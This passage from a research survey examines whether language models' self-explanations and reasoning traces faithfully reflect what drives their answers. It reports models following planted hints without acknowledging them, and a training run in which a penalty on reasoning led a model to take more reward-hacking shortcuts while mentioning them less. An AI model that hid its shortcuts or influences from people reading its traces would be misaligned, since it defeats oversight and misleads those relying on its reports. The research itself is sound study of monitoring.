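The evidence about the mechanism is limited because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. The model gave its explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, it could have used those digits to reach the answer, and the same explanation might have been accurate.

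Tracing a prompt of only a few dozen words takes hours of human effort, so most researchers test explanations by observing what the model does.

### Changing the input

The word-insertion test that Yuan and colleagues used comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), by Atanasova and colleagues. Suppose a model changes its label when "large" is inserted before "newspaper" in "A man is reading a newspaper". If the model's new explanation doesn't mention "large", the explanation leaves out a word that affected the label.

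Yuan and colleagues counted failures as a share of all items, including those where no insertion changed the label. A model whose labels rarely change can therefore score well even if its explanations are poor.

The test checks only whether an explanation mentions the inserted word, not whether it describes the word's effect correctly. Human-like explanations may be especially likely to fail this test. A person explaining why a man with a newspaper isn't asleep would have no reason to mention the newspaper's size, so a model that imitates people would leave it out too. An explanation that repeats the whole premise will always pass, because it mentions every inserted word.

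*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also objects that random insertions often produce text unlike anything the model would normally receive, and that changing one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors work together.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues recount that the models' reasoning traces never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right also didn't mention position when they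 explained their choice.

Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, do better but still often fail to mention hints they were given. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by putting a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

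A trace that doesn't mention a hint isn't always unfaithful. The hint might only lead the model to check one option first, and the model might then find good reasons for it. Anthropic's tracing of a model's internal computation can help show how the model used a hint. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written trace included an intermediate value of 0.8, and the internal tracing indicated that the model had worked backwards from the 4 to get it.

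In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The hints were of six kinds, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning trace and the final answer in these cases separately for keywords related to the hint.

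| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with keywords only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 final answers. Researchers who compare only a model's final answer with human explanations may therefore miss an influence that the trace mentions.

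These figures are uncertain, though, because the keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long trace that has nothing to do with the hint. A trace can also mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Some of the "trace only" cases may therefore not be admissions. Young also counts every wrong answer that matches the hint as following it, although the model might have given the same answer without the hint.

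Another weakness of hint tests is that they work only if models follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the test still works on some open models. The cases Young counted make up about 30% of all responses. With four options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, models would have to get about 90% of the questions wrong to match the hints that often by chance.

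### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Attribution methods can also score each input word by how much it contributed to an explanation. Researchers can then compare the words that most influenced the model's answer with those that most influenced its explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two small Llama models, a collection it calls the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank.

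For each multiple-choice question, the model first chose an answer and then wrote five explanations of it. The researchers calculated the importance of each word in the question for the answer and for each explanation. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (r_i − s_i)² / (m(m² − 1))

Here r_i is word i's rank by importance for the answer, s_i is its rank for the explanation, and m is the number of words. Suppose five words have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the explanation. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

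In one example, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails, and "sails" and "windy" were among the words that drove its choice. Its most consistent explanation, about wind filling the sails, scored 0.25, while its least consistent, which shifted the emphasis to calm seas, scored 0.08.

The results depend heavily on how researchers measure importance. Admoni and colleagues used two methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients (LIG). LIME hides random sets of words and estimates each word's effect from the change in the output's probability. LIG adds up the model's sensitivity to each word while gradually changing a blank input into the real one. Admoni and colleagues also compared the importance scores directly, using cosine similarity. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

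| Dataset | LIME, cosine | LIG, cosine | LIME, Spearman | LIG, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The explanations seem more consistent under LIME when measured by cosine similarity, but more consistent under LIG when measured by Spearman correlation. LIME and LIG were run on slightly different versions of the model, whose accuracy on ECQA differed by almost 5 points, but this difference is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Admoni and colleagues write that Spearman scores were consistently higher than cosine scores, but under LIME this model's Spearman scores were lower on both ARC datasets.

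They recommend Spearman correlation because it separates the five explanations of an answer more clearly, which makes it more useful for choosing among them. Some of that separation could come from noise in the importance scores, though. Even a perfect score would show only that the answer and the explanation depended on the same words, and the same words can support different reasons.

### Predicting what the model will do

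The invented models A and B from the beginning gave the same explanation, that nobody can read and sleep at the same time. An observer who believes this explanation will correctly predict how model A responds to a changed premise but will be wrong about model B, which responds only to the word "sleeping".

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures it by giving an observer, which is another language model, a question, the first model's answer and a related question. The observer predicts how the first model will answer the related question, once without its explanation and once with it. If the observer's accuracy is A₀ without explanations and A₁ with them, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

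NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Explanations that make every prediction correct score 100%, useless ones score 0%, and misleading ones score below 0%. Without the division, explanations would seem less useful whenever the model was already easy to predict.

The questions came from seven datasets, and most asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Each related question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so the changes were more realistic than random insertions. There were 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models under test and five observers.

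Explanations helped observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. This is the strongest evidence so far that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do. The smallest models did worst, but among the proprietary models, larger ones had no clear advantage.

The benefit varied by subject, from an average NSG of 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

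Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In the income dataset, changing someone's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made no difference, which suggests that these explanations weren't mainly hiding social bias.

Randomness in the models' answers causes some of the remaining errors, but most have another cause. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

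### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help an observer without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The table shows NSG for the three best models in each family, with differences in percentage points.

| Model family | Own explanations | Other families' explanations | Difference |
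|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from the models' access to their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma models, which don't write such traces, also had an advantage. Mayne and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, which wouldn't require them to observe their own reasoning.

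However, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from a good general account of why a model might give that answer, which another model could supply. The outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's job-application study could likewise predict what the women would report.

This matters for comparisons with human explanations because people may also give the reasons that many models share. The study didn't include human explanations. Adding them would show whether a human explanation of the same answer predicts the model's behavior as well as the model's own explanation does.

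How convincing an explanation is seems to be a poor guide to how well it predicts a model's behaviour. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment, from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but the explanations' persuasiveness didn't correlate with their predictive accuracy. It also warns that people may use their own knowledge of the world, instead of the explanation, to make predictions. The NSG reduces that problem by measuring how much better predictions are with explanations than without them.

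An explanation can help people predict a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 58 will correctly predict that it answers 94.

### Which kinds of explanation help prediction

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares several kinds of explanation on the same prediction task. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The models generated some of the explanations themselves. For others, the researchers used attribution to find the most influential part of the passage and described it in words, for example by writing "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" and then quoting the text. The table shows the increase in exactly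 correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

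Explanations that the models wrote after answering helped only a little. The gains aren't far below the 3.8 to 10.8 points in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. GPT-4o-mini's polished versions of the attributions did much worse than the plain template with a quoted sentence, so an explanation that is more like what a person would write can evidently be less informative to an observer.

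The large gains from traces may partly reflect how much the traces reveal about the passage. In one example, the observer had to predict a model's answer to the question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The trace already included the information that the passage doesn't mention that office, which nearly gives away the answer. An observer could use that information without learning anything about how the model reasons.

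Swapping traces between models supports this interpretation. Llama's traces raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. So roughly three quarters of the gain carried over to models that hadn't written the traces.

### The case against relying on reasoning traces

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace alone isn't enough to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

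- **Causal relevance.** Each step should matter to the conclusion. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion should depend on the reasoning in the trace and not on something else, such as a hint.
- **Completeness.** The trace should include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
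- **Soundness.** The steps should follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Models sometimes violate these conditions by correcting mistakes without saying so. In one example, a trace gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step. A reader who followed the steps literally would get a different answer from the model's, so the model must have used something that isn't in the trace.

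Soundness fits awkwardly with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly, but they then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. An accurate explanation from model B would be faithful because it reported the model's bad reasoning. Requiring soundness would favour explanations that people accept, which would make plausibility part of the definition again.

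They also count the addition case as a failure of completeness and describe this kind of trace as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because the model left out the two parallel paths that the tracing found and instead described carrying a 1, which is a different method. The model also gave this explanation after answering, so it wasn't a reasoning trace.

Their strongest practical point is that some researchers treat traces as an account of the model's reasoning. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved reasoning traces, and 21.7% relied on the traces in this way. The share was 40% for medical papers, though there were only 35. If traces often leave out what influenced the model's answer, some of these papers' conclusions don't hold.

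This is compatible with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still be unsafe to trust individually. Noah Siegel is an author of both papers. Barez and colleagues accept the use of traces for communication or monitoring, but want researchers to test their faithfulness before relying on them as explanations.

### How far the tests disagree

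Researchers who follow that advice still have to choose a test, and their choice can change the result. In a companion study, Young found that changing only the method of classifying the same kind of text can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

When measured by keywords, hints that cite a professor's opinion had the highest acknowledgment rate, with only 2.4% of cases containing no keyword in either the trace or the answer. But when a language model judged the full traces in another of Young's studies, it rated only 53.9% of such cases faithful, the lowest rate for any kind of hint. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor in its trace without acknowledging that the professor's opinion influenced its answer.

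Disagreement between measures of faithfulness can also affect a model's accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues ranked models' self-explanations by two published measures to choose worked examples for prompts. The rankings differed substantially, so the prompts contained different explanations, and this affected how accurately the models answered new questions. Choosing the explanations that scored as most faithful improved performance only slightly on average and sometimes lowered it.

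Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. Mayne and colleagues separate two kinds of faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the reasoning process, and whether the model used the explanation to reach its answer. For example, a summary written after the answer can be accurate even though it had no effect on the answer, and a trace that affected the answer can still leave out a hint. Other researchers argue that most tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which needn't reveal its internal process.

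In the addition example, only internal tracing revealed that the model's explanation didn't match its computation, which shows how much the other tests can miss. If someone changed 36 to 38, the model's answer would change to 97 and its explanation would presumably mention the 8, so the explanation would pass a test based on changing the input. A hint test wouldn't apply, because nobody planted a hint. The answer and the explanation would probably depend on the same digits, so a comparison of attributions might find them consistent. An observer who believed the explanation would also predict the model's sums correctly.

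A model that passes one of these tests has therefore avoided one kind of failure. Researchers who call an explanation faithful should name the test they used and, ideally, report results from more than one.

### Training explanations to look right

Training can make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

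*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% figure is for how often hacking-related terms appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

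If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. Someone reading the traces would have seen slightly fewer mentions of shortcuts while the model was taking more of them.

Google's run is only an analogy for training models to give human-like explanations, because it penalised shortcuts and didn't reward resemblance to people. But the same thing could happen if a reward depended only on an explanation's text. A score for similarity to human explanations would be low if model B reported its shortcut and high if it gave model A's reason instead. Training on that score would teach model B to give model A's reason but wouldn't require it to stop using the shortcut.

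Training doesn't have to reduce faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* analyzes successive versions of the Olmo 3 model and suggests that faithfulness may increase during the later stages of training. Yuan and colleagues' graph-based training also reduced failures on the word-insertion test.

Researchers can reward faithfulness more directly, but they may improve only the measure they use. Admoni and colleagues trained their models to prefer explanations whose important words matched those of the answer. This improved consistency, even on other datasets, without making the answers less accurate. But the improvement didn't carry over from one attribution method to the other, so the models may have learned to score well on a particular method instead of describing themselves better. Mayne and colleagues propose rewarding explanations that help observers predict the model, which would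 at least tie the reward to the model's behaviour.

The methods that taught small models to imitate individual VariErr annotators would allow a more direct test than Google's run because, unlike that run, they reward models for resembling people. Researchers could measure, before and after this training, how well a model's explanations predict its labels on altered sentence pairs. If the explanations became more human-like but predicted the labels less well, the training would have made them more plausible but less faithful.
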